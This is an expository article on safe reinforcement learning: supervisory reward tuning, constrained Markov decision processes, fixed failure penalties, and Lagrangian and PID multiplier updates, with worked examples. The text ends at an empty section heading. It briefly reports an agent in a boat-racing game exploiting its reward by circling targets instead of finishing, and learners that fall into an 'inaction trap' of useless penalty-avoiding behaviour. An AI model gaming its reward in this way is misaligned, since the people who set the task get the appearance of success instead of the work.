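# Supervisory reward tuning: changing a reinforcement learner's reward to keep its control policy within safety constraints

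## Rewards, constraints and the supervisor above the learner

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. A designer usually fixes the reward formula before training starts. Supervisory reward tuning adds a second controller, the supervisor, above the learner. The supervisor monitors the learned behaviour and changes the reward formula when that behaviour breaks a safety limit or looks likely to.

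A reward that produces safe control under some conditions can fail to do so when they change. In *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy*, Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that had learned to change lanes cleanly under one set of vehicle dynamics. When the dynamics changed partway through, the car began to weave and left its lane, although its reward was the same as before. They motivate the work with the example of road friction. A car holds its target speed safely on a normal road, but then the friction changes, perhaps because of rain, and the reward still scores the car against the old target speed. The controller can hold that speed and break the safety limit, or respect the limit and never reach the target. In the second case, they argue, the car may wander without getting anywhere.

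The problem extends beyond cars. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms optimise task performance without guaranteeing safety, either during training or after deployment.

### Policy, reward and return

The state is the information the controller uses to choose an action. For the lane-changing car, it consists of the lateral position, heading, slip angle and rate of turn. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and for the car that action is a steering angle. The rule can be probabilistic. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a map from each state to a probability for every action.

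The reward scores a single step, but the learner maximises something longer-sighted, the return. This is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so the learner maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs. The value of a state is the expected return from that state.

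Discounting matters for safety because accidents are often many steps away. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a crash fifty steps ahead reduces the learner's current return by only about half a point. If heading towards that crash gains one point now, the learner gets a higher return by doing so, other things equal.

Most control tasks also have several goals at once. The car should stay near the lane centre and point along the road, without jerking the wheel back and forth. Designers add these goals together with weights, so that r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … . Mustafa and colleagues start with a weight of 10 on the square of each state error and 2 on the square of the steering angle. Their learner minimises this sum; control engineers tend to write costs where computer scientists write rewards, and only the sign differs. An error of half a metre then adds 2.5 to the sum, while a steering angle of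 0.1 radians adds 0.02. The physics of the car doesn't determine the relative weights, so the designer guesses them and can test the guess only under conditions that somebody thought of in advance.

Mustafa and colleagues argue that designers generally cannot foresee which circumstances will cause violations, because models contain errors, environments change in unknown ways, and human operators intervene. This is their answer to the objection that a designer could simply write a better reward formula, with one set of weights for dry roads and another for wet ones. It is a good argument against relying on complete foresight but a weaker one against partial foresight, since a designer who knows about rain can account for it in the formula.

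A reward can also be wrong from the start. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that learning agents exploit bad reward functions, and that good ones are hard to design for complex tasks. In an OpenAI demonstration, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly without finishing the course by circling and hitting the same targets repeatedly. The lane-changing car's reward, by contrast, was good enough until the conditions changed.

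### Three kinds of safety constraint

A designer can set a limit on near misses and let the reward describe the task, instead of deciding how much task performance a near miss is worth. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a cost, which measures unsafe behaviour at each step, and a cost limit d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A policy that meets every constraint is called feasible, as is a problem for which at least one such policy exists.

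This limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular formulations, and it comes in several versions. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a limit on the discounted sum of costs, a limit on the mean cost per step, and a requirement that the total stay under the limit with some minimum probability. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of the expected-sum version to the way reward and cost combine. If the two share a discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc equals the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost, where the multiplier λ is the weight on cost in the learner's reward. Much of reward tuning relies on this equality, which lets a learner with no method for handling constraints work on a constrained problem, provided that somebody else picks λ and supplies the combined reward.

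Vignola and colleagues state that their limit applies to an average, with no guarantee that any particular run stays below it. This is a weakness, because a single run can go far over the limit. A toy problem from Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, makes the gap easy to compute. An agent can go left or right. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode. If the limit on expected damage is 5, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability 5/6 every time. Its average damage is exactly 5, so it meets the constraint. But one episode in six does no damage, about one in three does more than 5 units, and roughly one in fifteen does 15 or more, at least three times the limit.

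A policy that counts its moves could instead go left five times and then go right. It would also earn 5 and do 5 units of damage, but on every run. The two policies have the same average reward and average cost, but the difference between them matters to anyone responsible for the bad runs. The better policy needs memory, though. Among policies that see only the current state, the only one that never exceeds 5 units of damage always goes right and earns nothing.

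For many hazards, the natural constraint is therefore a limit on every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as C(s, a, s′) ≤ w for every transition, where C is the cost of moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and w is the maximum cost allowed for a single step. Collision avoidance needs this kind of constraint, and so does a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A low average cost is not enough in these cases, because one early release breaks the glass.

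Limits on expected cost and limits on the chance of failure are related but not interchangeable. Wachi and colleagues connect the two using the fact that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Holding the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 therefore also holds the chance of any failure to 1 per cent. The reverse does not follow, because a robot that gets stuck in a danger zone for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred meets the 1 per cent target but averages half an unsafe step per run. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable cost can imply a limit on the probability of collision, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. A designer could also set the cumulative limit to zero, which rules out violations if costs are never negative, but Gu and colleagues warn that so strict a limit may ruin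 task performance.

The third kind of constraint is a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Signal temporal logic is a version for continuous signals such as position or speed. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the car is less than 1 m from the lane centre". Operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each with an optional time window, turn these into requirements on a whole trajectory. "Always within 1 m" is the same as a limit at every step. Temporal logic is more useful for requirements about order and deadlines, such as "reach the new lane within four seconds".

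Signal temporal logic gives a margin, called the robustness degree, as well as a verdict of true or false. For the lane requirement, the margin at any moment is 1 m minus the car's distance from the centre. The robustness degree of an "always" requirement is the smallest margin over the trajectory. Suppose the car is 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.3 m off centre. The margins are 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 m, so the robustness degree is 0.3, which means the car met the requirement with 30 cm to spare. If the car had drifted as far as 1.2 m off centre, the robustness degree would have been −0.2, even if it had stayed near the centre the rest of the time. An "eventually" requirement uses the largest margin instead, since one success is enough. When several requirements are joined by "and", the combined robustness degree is the smallest of their individual ones.

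This makes the robustness degree useful for a supervisor. A margin that shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 gives some warning before the first violation, whereas a count of violations stays at zero until it happens. But when the requirements concern different quantities, such as metres of lane offset and radians of slip, taking the smallest number compares unlike units. The designer then has to scale them, which brings back some of the guesswork about weights.

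### The two-layer design

Kapoor and colleagues propose temporal logic as an alternative to reward functions. Mustafa and colleagues object to defining the reward by logic alone, because a learner that receives only a signal of whether it satisfied a formula gets sparse feedback, and because the formula leaves out other aims such as saving energy or time. They keep a numerical reward for the task and put the logic in the supervisor above the learner.

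In this design, the lower-layer learner optimises its current reward without using the safety requirements. The supervisory layer, called the metacognitive layer, tracks the robustness degree and controls the reward parameters, which are the setpoint (the target value the learner steers towards) and the weights on the sub-goals. On the slippery road, the supervisor might lower the target speed or raise the weight on lane position relative to the others.

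The supervisor sets the reward's parameters, and the learner finds the best policy it can for that reward and drives with it. The supervisor does nothing as long as the safety margin looks adequate. When the margin shrinks, the supervisor chooses new parameters and the learner finds a new policy. The supervisor therefore acts far less often than the policy, which picks a steering angle at every moment.

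Optimising performance and satisfying safety constraints together is hard, particularly when the system's dynamics are uncertain. Mustafa and colleagues argue that separating the two tasks makes the problem much simpler. The supervisor also does not depend on a particular learning algorithm. The disadvantage of this design is that the supervisor can act on safety only through the learner, so the old policy stays in control until the new one is ready.

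Supervisory reward tuning is easy to confuse with reward shaping, an older practice that also changes a learner's reward. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to a goal, primarily to speed up learning without changing the policy that the learner ends up with. Supervisory reward tuning is meant to change that policy, so the intervention fails if the learner settles on the same policy as before.

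### A small example and four positions

Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 with an average cost of 5, and the slow one earns 6 with an average cost of 1. The limit on average cost is 3.

The people responsible for this robot have four options. They can choose a sufficiently large penalty on cost before training and leave it fixed. They can start with some multiplier and keep correcting it based on the violations that occur, though *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) treats finding a suitable multiplier, and adjusting it effectively during learning, as the key challenge of working with multipliers. Mustafa and colleagues would have the supervisor predict violations and change the reward before they happen. The fourth option is to leave the reward unchanged and install an action filter of the kind Zhao and colleagues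 describe, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces an unsafe one before the robot carries it out.

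## The case for one well-chosen penalty

The simplest alternative to a supervisor is a large, fixed penalty that the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the system fails, for instance when a robot falls over. Engineers often do this, usually choosing the penalty's size by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give the practice a sound basis by proving that, under assumptions they regard as mild, there is a finite penalty above which the best policy is safe and performs the task as well as any safe policy can.

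Since every larger penalty works too, the designer can set a high one without finding the exact number. This seriously challenges the case for a supervisor. Mustafa and colleagues argued that nobody can foresee all the conditions a controller will meet, but a high enough penalty covers many conditions without the designer having to list them. The reward for their lane-changing car also had no separate penalty for leaving the lane, so the car's failure is weak evidence against a reward that includes one.

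### Viable states and the penalised problem

The failure set contains every state that the system must never enter. Avoiding these states requires looking more than one step ahead. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot driving along a shelf. It fails when it hits the floor, but failure is unavoidable once it has rolled over the edge. They therefore define a viable state as one from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. The robot's viable states are the positions on the shelf. For a car heading towards a wall, viability depends on speed as well as position, since a car 10 m away can brake in time only if it is moving slowly enough.

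A policy is safe if it never fails, whichever viable state it starts from. The constrained problem is to find the safe policy with the highest return. The penalised problem allows any policy but subtracts p from the reward only when the system fails. With discount factor γ, a failure after T steps lowers the return by pγᵀ.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

The theorem covers deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that rewards are bounded, the starting state is viable and an optimal policy exists. The most substantial assumption is that once the system leaves the viable states, it fails within some maximum time, whatever the controller does.

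This holds automatically when there are finitely many states and actions, but it can fail in smooth mathematical models. A standard model of walking, for example, implies that a robot can take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are useful for control but inaccurate at the edge of the viable states, and that when a fall is unavoidable, real robots and people fall in finite time.

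Under these assumptions, there is a threshold p* such that for any penalty above p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem is both safe and optimal for the constrained problem. The proof compares the values of viable and non-viable states. From a non-viable state, failure comes within T steps, so the penalty lowers the value by at least pγᵀ. Increasing p therefore makes the value of these states arbitrarily low. The value of a viable state cannot fall arbitrarily low, because a safe policy from that state never incurs the penalty.

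At some finite penalty p, even the worst viable state has a higher value than the best non-viable state, by enough to outweigh any extra reward for the step that leaves the viable set. An optimal policy therefore never leaves. It never incurs the penalty either, so it maximises the original reward among safe policies. Raising p further only lowers the value of non-viable states.

The proof also gives a formula for a sufficient penalty in discrete time:

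p* = [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + D/γ − V] / γᵀ

Here T is the maximum time to failure, R is the largest reward available outside the viable states, and V is the lowest value of any viable state when the policy must be safe. D is the largest reward for a step that does not keep the system viable, minus the smallest reward for a step that does.

### Delayed failures need larger penalties

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the learner has two options. The safe one earns 0.2 a step forever, which is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The risky one earns 3 a step for two steps and then ends in irreversible failure. Its rewards are worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7, and the failure penalty p, discounted over two steps, subtracts 0.81p. The learner prefers the safe option only if 5.7 − 0.81p is less than 2, so p must exceed 3.7/0.81, or about 4.6. The general formula gives 7.6 because it allows for one more reward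 at the moment of failure.

If failure comes after ten steps instead, the risky rewards are worth 19.5 and discounting reduces the penalty to 35 per cent of its size, so the penalty must exceed about 50. The table shows how quickly the minimum penalty grows as failure comes later, and how much it depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe option is worth 20, so a risky option that lasts only two steps is unattractive even without a penalty.

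| Steps before failure | Minimum penalty, γ = 0.9 | Minimum penalty, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | none needed |
| 10 | 50 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 50 | 5,400 | 163 |

A penalty that is more than enough for quick failures can thus be far too small for slow ones. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the first bad state when it leads inevitably to another. In the ten-step example, a penalty one step after the risky choice needs to be only about 20, compared with 50 at the crash. But the designer has to know that the crash has become inevitable, and designers rarely know accurately where the viable states end.

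A longer time horizon doesn't always lower the minimum penalty. In the shelf example, the robot receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling. For a fall lasting one unit of time, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 6.9 when the learner's time horizon is 0.5, and about 4.2 when it is 1.5. Beyond that, the minimum rises towards 6, because a learner with a longer horizon gives more weight to the negative reward from the long drive.

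The minimum penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed penalties for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. The minimum rose to 111 when they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, which also rewarded it for passing through too fast to recover. With a reward that was instead reduced for high speed and thrust, the minimum was 136, because the reductions lowered the value of some viable states. Designers often add such rewards to make learning easier, but doing so can make an existing penalty too small.

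### Guaranteeing performance as well as safety

A failure penalty rules out failure but does not ensure that the controller finishes its task on time. In *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues (2023) design a fixed reward that covers both. They require the system to reach a goal region within a set time and then stay there for at least another set time. They use "reward shaping" broadly, since the terms they add to the reward are meant to change which policy is best.

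The method takes any bounded reward, adds a bonus for every step in the goal region and a penalty for leaving it, and sets a threshold for the return. De Lellis and colleagues choose the bonus, penalty and threshold so that a run that never arrives, arrives late or leaves too early cannot exceed the threshold, while a run that is always in the goal region does. Any run with a return above the threshold therefore meets the requirement. If at least one policy achieves such a return, the optimal policy also meets the requirement. Some runs that meet the requirement still fall below the threshold.

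With an original reward of zero, a discount factor of 0.9, a deadline of ten steps and a threshold of 10, the bonus must be more than 1 and at most about 2.87. At a bonus of 2.8, a system that arrives at step 10 and stays has a return of 10.8, while one that arrives at step 11 and stays has a return of 9.8. Keeping the system there until step 20 requires an exit penalty of about 130, and keeping it there until step 50 requires about 3,100. The penalty must grow because the learner discounts later exits more heavily.

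De Lellis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In each, the learner had 500 steps to reach the goal and then had to stay there for 1,000. In the first task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The original reward never fell below about −16 per step, but the method required a bonus of about 15,000 and an exit penalty of about 35 billion. The learner solved the task in all five training sessions, although its returns fell during training. They fell because, as it got better at reaching the goal, random exploratory actions knocked it out again more often and triggered the penalty.

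The second task was to land a spacecraft, with a neural network as the learner and an exit penalty of about 7 billion. All five sessions succeeded as well. But the simulator stopped each training run once the craft had landed, so the craft never left the goal region and the learner never received the exit penalty. The experiment supports using the bonus but provides little evidence about whether a neural network can learn from a penalty in the billions.

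De Lellis and colleagues acknowledge that rewards with rare, huge values can hamper learning. Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics and does not guarantee that a policy meeting the chosen requirement exists. The method has not replaced tuning by hand. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes translating settling time and steady-state error into rewards as particularly challenging, and relies on intuition to adjust the weights.

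### Choosing the number in practice

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, because they do not know the time to failure, the edge of the set of viable states or the values inside it. Designers could choose an enormous penalty instead, but that can lead to poor exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned, so that small errors have large effects. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although the theorem also holds for any larger one.

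The theorem also describes only the optimal policy, so it does not guarantee safety while the learner is still making mistakes. It assumes, too, that each state has its own exact value. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so fitting a value of −5,000 just beyond the edge can distort its estimates on the safe side. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case.

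Later work qualifies the theorem for the many algorithms in use that add a bonus for random action choices, weighted by a number called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, because the policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. A finite penalty can still make the most likely action safe in every viable state, and a controller can use that action alone after training. The minimum penalty needed for this grows with the temperature. If the penalty applies only at failure, the minimum also grows exponentially with the length of the longest path from the edge of the viable states to failure.

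The shape of the penalty also affects whether a finite coefficient can enforce the limit. Some methods penalise the excess, which is the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. For example, suppose each unit of excess adds one unit of reward. If the penalty is ρ times the squared excess, the best excess is 1/(2ρ), which is never zero. If the penalty is ρ times the excess, any ρ above 1 removes the violation. Large coefficients also make training noisier and policies too cautious, according to the paper.

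Too much caution can lead a learner to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) describes an "inaction trap", in which a learner trained mainly on penalties settles on useless behaviour that avoids them. It recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and rewarding compliant behaviour as well as penalising violations. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues saw a similar problem in a simulated hopping robot with a failure penalty of 500. At higher temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

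Several papers try to derive the penalty instead of guessing it. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) gives ranges for the reward weights within which the best policy matches that of the constrained problem. It calls the exact version impractical because that version rules out rewards that guide the learner towards the goal and needs a bound on total cost that is hard to estimate in advance. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which concerns learning from a fixed set of recorded data, works directly on value estimates, calculating how low those of unsafe actions must be to fall below those of safe ones. *ROSARL* (2023) estimates a penalty from the learner's own values during training, and reports safer policies than those produced by popular constraint-based methods. The designer then doesn't have to guess the penalty, but it is no longer fixed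 in advance.

### When no policy is free of risk

Random disturbances weaken the case further. Massiani and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that their result carries over if there are states from which some policy can avoid failure despite every possible disturbance. If there are no such states, they expect the penalty to harm task performance.

For a drone in gusty weather, suppose flying fast earns a reward of 10 with a 2 per cent chance of a crash, flying slowly earns 6 with a 0.5 per cent chance, and staying parked earns nothing with a 0.1 per cent chance. Ignoring discounting, a crash penalty below about 267 makes fast flight the best choice, and one above 1,500 keeps the drone parked. Only a penalty between the two produces slow flight. The advice to set a high penalty fails here because the penalty determines how much reward the drone gives up to reduce risk, and a high enough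 penalty makes it give up the task. For limits that allow some risk, Massiani and colleagues also show that a single penalty may not make every optimal policy acceptable.

In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) recover a guarantee for random systems in which some policy never exceeds the cost limit. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state, which gives the policy the kind of memory that the agent in Castellano and colleagues' toy problem needed. If a run exceeds the limit, they subtract λ times its total cost from the return.

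Suppose the best policy that ignores cost earns a reward of 10, and the best one that never exceeds a cost limit of 4 earns 6. The optimal policy under the penalty must score at least 6 after the penalty is subtracted, and it cannot earn more than 10, so its expected penalty is at most 4. Each violation incurs a penalty of at least 4λ, so the chance of a violation is at most 1/λ. This bound is 10 per cent when λ is 10 and 1 per cent when λ is 100.

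This bound ensures that the policy meets the risk limit, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary. The bound also depends on two returns that the designer would have to know before training. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models under a worst-case cost limit, points out that if no policy can meet the limit, every policy incurs the penalty even as it grows without bound. Jiang and colleagues vary λ in their own training algorithm, cutting it from an initial value by 5 per cent whenever the highest cost in recent episodes stays within the limit, until it reaches a floor.

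## The case for adjusting the penalty from measured violations

A designer who cannot calculate a good penalty before training can adjust it based on training results. Jiang and colleagues only lowered the penalty, doing so when recent episodes stayed within the limit. The multiplier method raises the weight on cost when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. It is the simplest kind of supervisor, since it monitors one number and changes one reward parameter by a fixed rule.

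### The Lagrangian and the update rule

The method comes from constrained optimisation, which combines an objective and a constraint in a single expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost, d is the cost limit and λ is the multiplier. A policy loses λ for every unit of cost above the limit and gains λ for every unit below it.

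For a given multiplier, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore it and maximise the return from the combined reward r − λc. After each period of training, called an epoch here, the supervisor measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + step × (measured cost − limit))

The maximum stops the multiplier from going negative, which would reward the learner for unsafe behaviour. The step size sets how strongly the supervisor reacts. If the step size is zero, the multiplier never changes and the method reduces to a fixed penalty.

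### The delivery robot, epoch by epoch

The delivery robot from the first section has a cost limit of 3. Its fast policy scores 10 − 5λ and its slow one 6 − λ, so the learner prefers the fast policy until λ reaches 1, where the two tie. Suppose that ties go to the slow policy, the step size is 0.1, the multiplier λ starts at zero, and the learner finds the best policy immediately.

| Epoch | Multiplier | Score of fast | Score of slow | Policy used | Cost | Change in multiplier |
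|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 9 | 5.8 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 8 | 5.6 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7 | 5.4 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | slow | 1 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 6 | 5.2 | fast | 5 | +0.2 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | slow | 1 | −0.2 |

The robot breaks the limit in each of the first five epochs. From then on the multiplier alternates between 1.0 and 0.8, and the robot alternates between slow and fast. Its cost averages 3, exactly the limit, and its reward averages 8. Neither policy achieves this alone, because the fast one breaks the limit and the slow one earns only 6. But the robot still exceeds the limit every second epoch. That may be acceptable if the cost measures motor wear, which adds up over months, and unacceptable if it counts near misses with pedestrians.

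The early violations follow from how the multiplier is updated. As long as the multiplier never hits zero, it equals the step size times the total excess so far. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a memory of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirement. For the multiplier to reach 1 with a step size of 0.1, the robot must accumulate a total excess of 10, which takes five epochs at 2 units each. With a step size of 0.01, it would take fifty. A step size of 0.5 cuts the initial violations to a single epoch, but the multiplier then jumps between 0 and 1.

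### Why the learner has to adapt faster than the multiplier

In practice, a learner needs many updates to find a new policy after its reward changes. If the multiplier keeps changing in the meantime, the supervisor measures the violations of a policy trained on an outdated reward.

Suppose the robot drives with the policy that suited the multiplier three epochs earlier. It now breaks the limit in the first eight epochs, and the multiplier climbs to 1.6 before the robot slows down. The same delay then keeps the robot slow for too long. The multiplier ends up swinging between 0.2 and 1.6. The average cost still tends to 3, but the cost stays above the limit for seven epochs at a time, then below it for seven.

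Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed such a delay in a small simulated task. After roughly 382,000 training runs, the multiplier passed the value at which the best policy changes, but the learner's policy did not change until about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

The standard remedy is to update the multiplier much more slowly than the policy. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) requires the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's to shrink towards zero during training. The learner can then nearly finish adapting to the current reward before the multiplier changes it appreciably.

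The algorithm updates the critic, which estimates values, fastest, followed by the policy and then the multiplier. The critic learns from r − λc using discounted costs, whereas the supervisor updates the multiplier from the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. A designer can therefore limit a quantity such as average motor torque, which a discounted sum does not represent exactly.

Tessler and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training converges with probability one to a policy that meets the limit. The most demanding assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the limit, so a learner that only reduced cost would never get stuck at an unsafe policy. This is plausible for a limit on torque, since a robot can always apply none, but less plausible if the robot has to keep moving to avoid falling over. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the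 policy earns as much reward as the limit allows.

In tests on six simulated robots with average torque limited to 25 per cent, three finished within the limit and three slightly above it, at 25.2, 26 and 26.7 per cent. Fixed penalty weights transferred badly between robots. A weight of 0.1 left the humanoid above the limit, at 28.5 per cent, but cut the torque of the two-legged "half-cheetah" to about 14 per cent and its reward to roughly zero.

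### Proportional, integral and derivative terms

If the multiplier is slowed down, the learner may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They wanted a multiplier that reacts quickly without oscillating, and found one in control engineering.

Their starting point is that the standard update is integral control, in which a controller adds up past errors and acts on the total. Such controllers tend to overshoot, because the total keeps growing until the error changes sign and then takes time to come down again. Stooke and colleagues replace the update with a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard design in engineering:

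λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × total excess + K_D × rise in cost)

The excess is the latest measured cost minus the limit. The total excess is its running sum, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. The rise in cost is the increase since the previous measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are gains that the designer chooses, and setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

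The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. For the delivery robot with a three-epoch delay, adding a proportional gain of 0.2 to the integral gain of 0.1 shortens the first run of violations from eight epochs to six and later runs from seven to four. The multiplier still swings widely, between 0 and 1.6, because this robot has only two policies to choose from and cannot slow down gradually.

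The integral term is still necessary because the other two terms, which depend on the excess and the rise in cost, are zero when the cost is steady at the limit of 3. The robot needs a multiplier of about 1 to stay at that limit, and only the accumulated total can supply it.

The derivative term responds to rising cost before a violation occurs. If the cost rises from 1 to 2 under a limit of 3, the other two terms reduce the penalty because the cost is still below the limit, while the derivative term increases it. Stooke and colleagues ignore falls in cost when computing this term, so that it opposes increases without holding back improvements. The term is a simple form of prediction, though it extrapolates from a single number and does not model what caused the rise.

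The controller was tested in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals among randomly placed hazards. The ordinary update produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most tasks. A larger integral gain reduced the oscillations but also the reward, because the penalty swung between extremes and disrupted learning. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training in all four tasks compared, for integral gains below 0.1. Above that value, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. In a demanding task with a four-legged robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

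The gains also depend on the units of reward. If the delivery robot earned 100 and 60 instead of 10 and 6, the two policies would tie at a multiplier of 10, which would take fifty violating epochs to reach with a step of 0.1. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost part of each policy update to match the size of the reward part. Learning then looked nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

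### Learning the step size

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, keep the ordinary multiplier update but adjust its step size during training. Their method, MetaL, in effect adds a third layer that tunes the supervisor. MetaL first updates the multiplier and the learner as usual. It then tests the updated critic on data held back from that update and calculates how a different step size would have changed the critic's error. The result is a meta-gradient, which gives the direction to change the step size to reduce that error.

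In a simulated pole-balancing task with an achievable cost limit, the step size rose while violations were frequent and fell once the cost was close to the limit, so the multiplier moved quickly when far from a suitable value and settled once near one.

When the limit was unachievable, the step size shrank almost to zero and the multiplier stopped changing, although the violations continued. The learner then maximised its reward with the penalty stuck at that level. Calian and colleagues intended this, since they designed MetaL for limits that may be set wrongly and whose violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. Across their tests, MetaL earned more reward than the ordinary multiplier method but exceeded the limit by more on average.

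The delivery robot shows why the ordinary update does badly with such limits. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the robot has a third policy, standing still on the pavement, which earns nothing and has a cost of 0.8. No policy meets the limit, so the multiplier keeps growing. Once it passes 30, the learner prefers standing still to driving slowly, and gives up all its reward to reduce the cost from 1 to 0.8. MetaL is designed to avoid this outcome. But a multiplier that keeps growing is also a useful sign that the limit is impossible to meet, and a supervisor that freezes the multiplier loses that sign. For a hard safety limit, settling for a fixed penalty while violations continue is the wrong response.

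### Zero duality gap

The multiplier method searches only among policies that are optimal for some weighting of reward and cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, for a broad class of problems, this restriction does not make the method miss the best safe policy.

The dual function gives, for each multiplier, the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves. It is never below the best reward available within the limit, because a policy that meets the limit gets its full reward plus a bonus for any slack. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes this upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best reward within the limit.

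For the delivery robot with its original limit of 3, the fast policy has a Lagrangian of 10 − 2λ and the slow one 6 + 2λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 8. If the robot must commit to one policy, the best reward within the limit is 6, so the gap is 2. If it can choose a policy by tossing a fair coin before each delivery, it earns 8 on average at an average cost of 3, so the gap is zero.

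Paternain and colleagues show that randomised policies close the gap in general, provided that rewards are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which is the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and any weighted average of two policies' shares is achieved by some third policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost limit, and each point on its curve is optimal for some weighting of reward and cost.

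The theorem covers all possible policies, but learners use neural networks, which can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues bound the extra gap this creates by an amount proportional to the error with which a network can imitate an arbitrary policy. The bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor γ of 0.99. They acknowledge that most networks in use cannot closely imitate every policy, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the spread, of a bell curve over actions. For example, a bell curve cannot represent an even mix of fast and slow driving, because its centre would lie at a medium speed, which may be worse than either.

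### Convergence of averages and of the last policy

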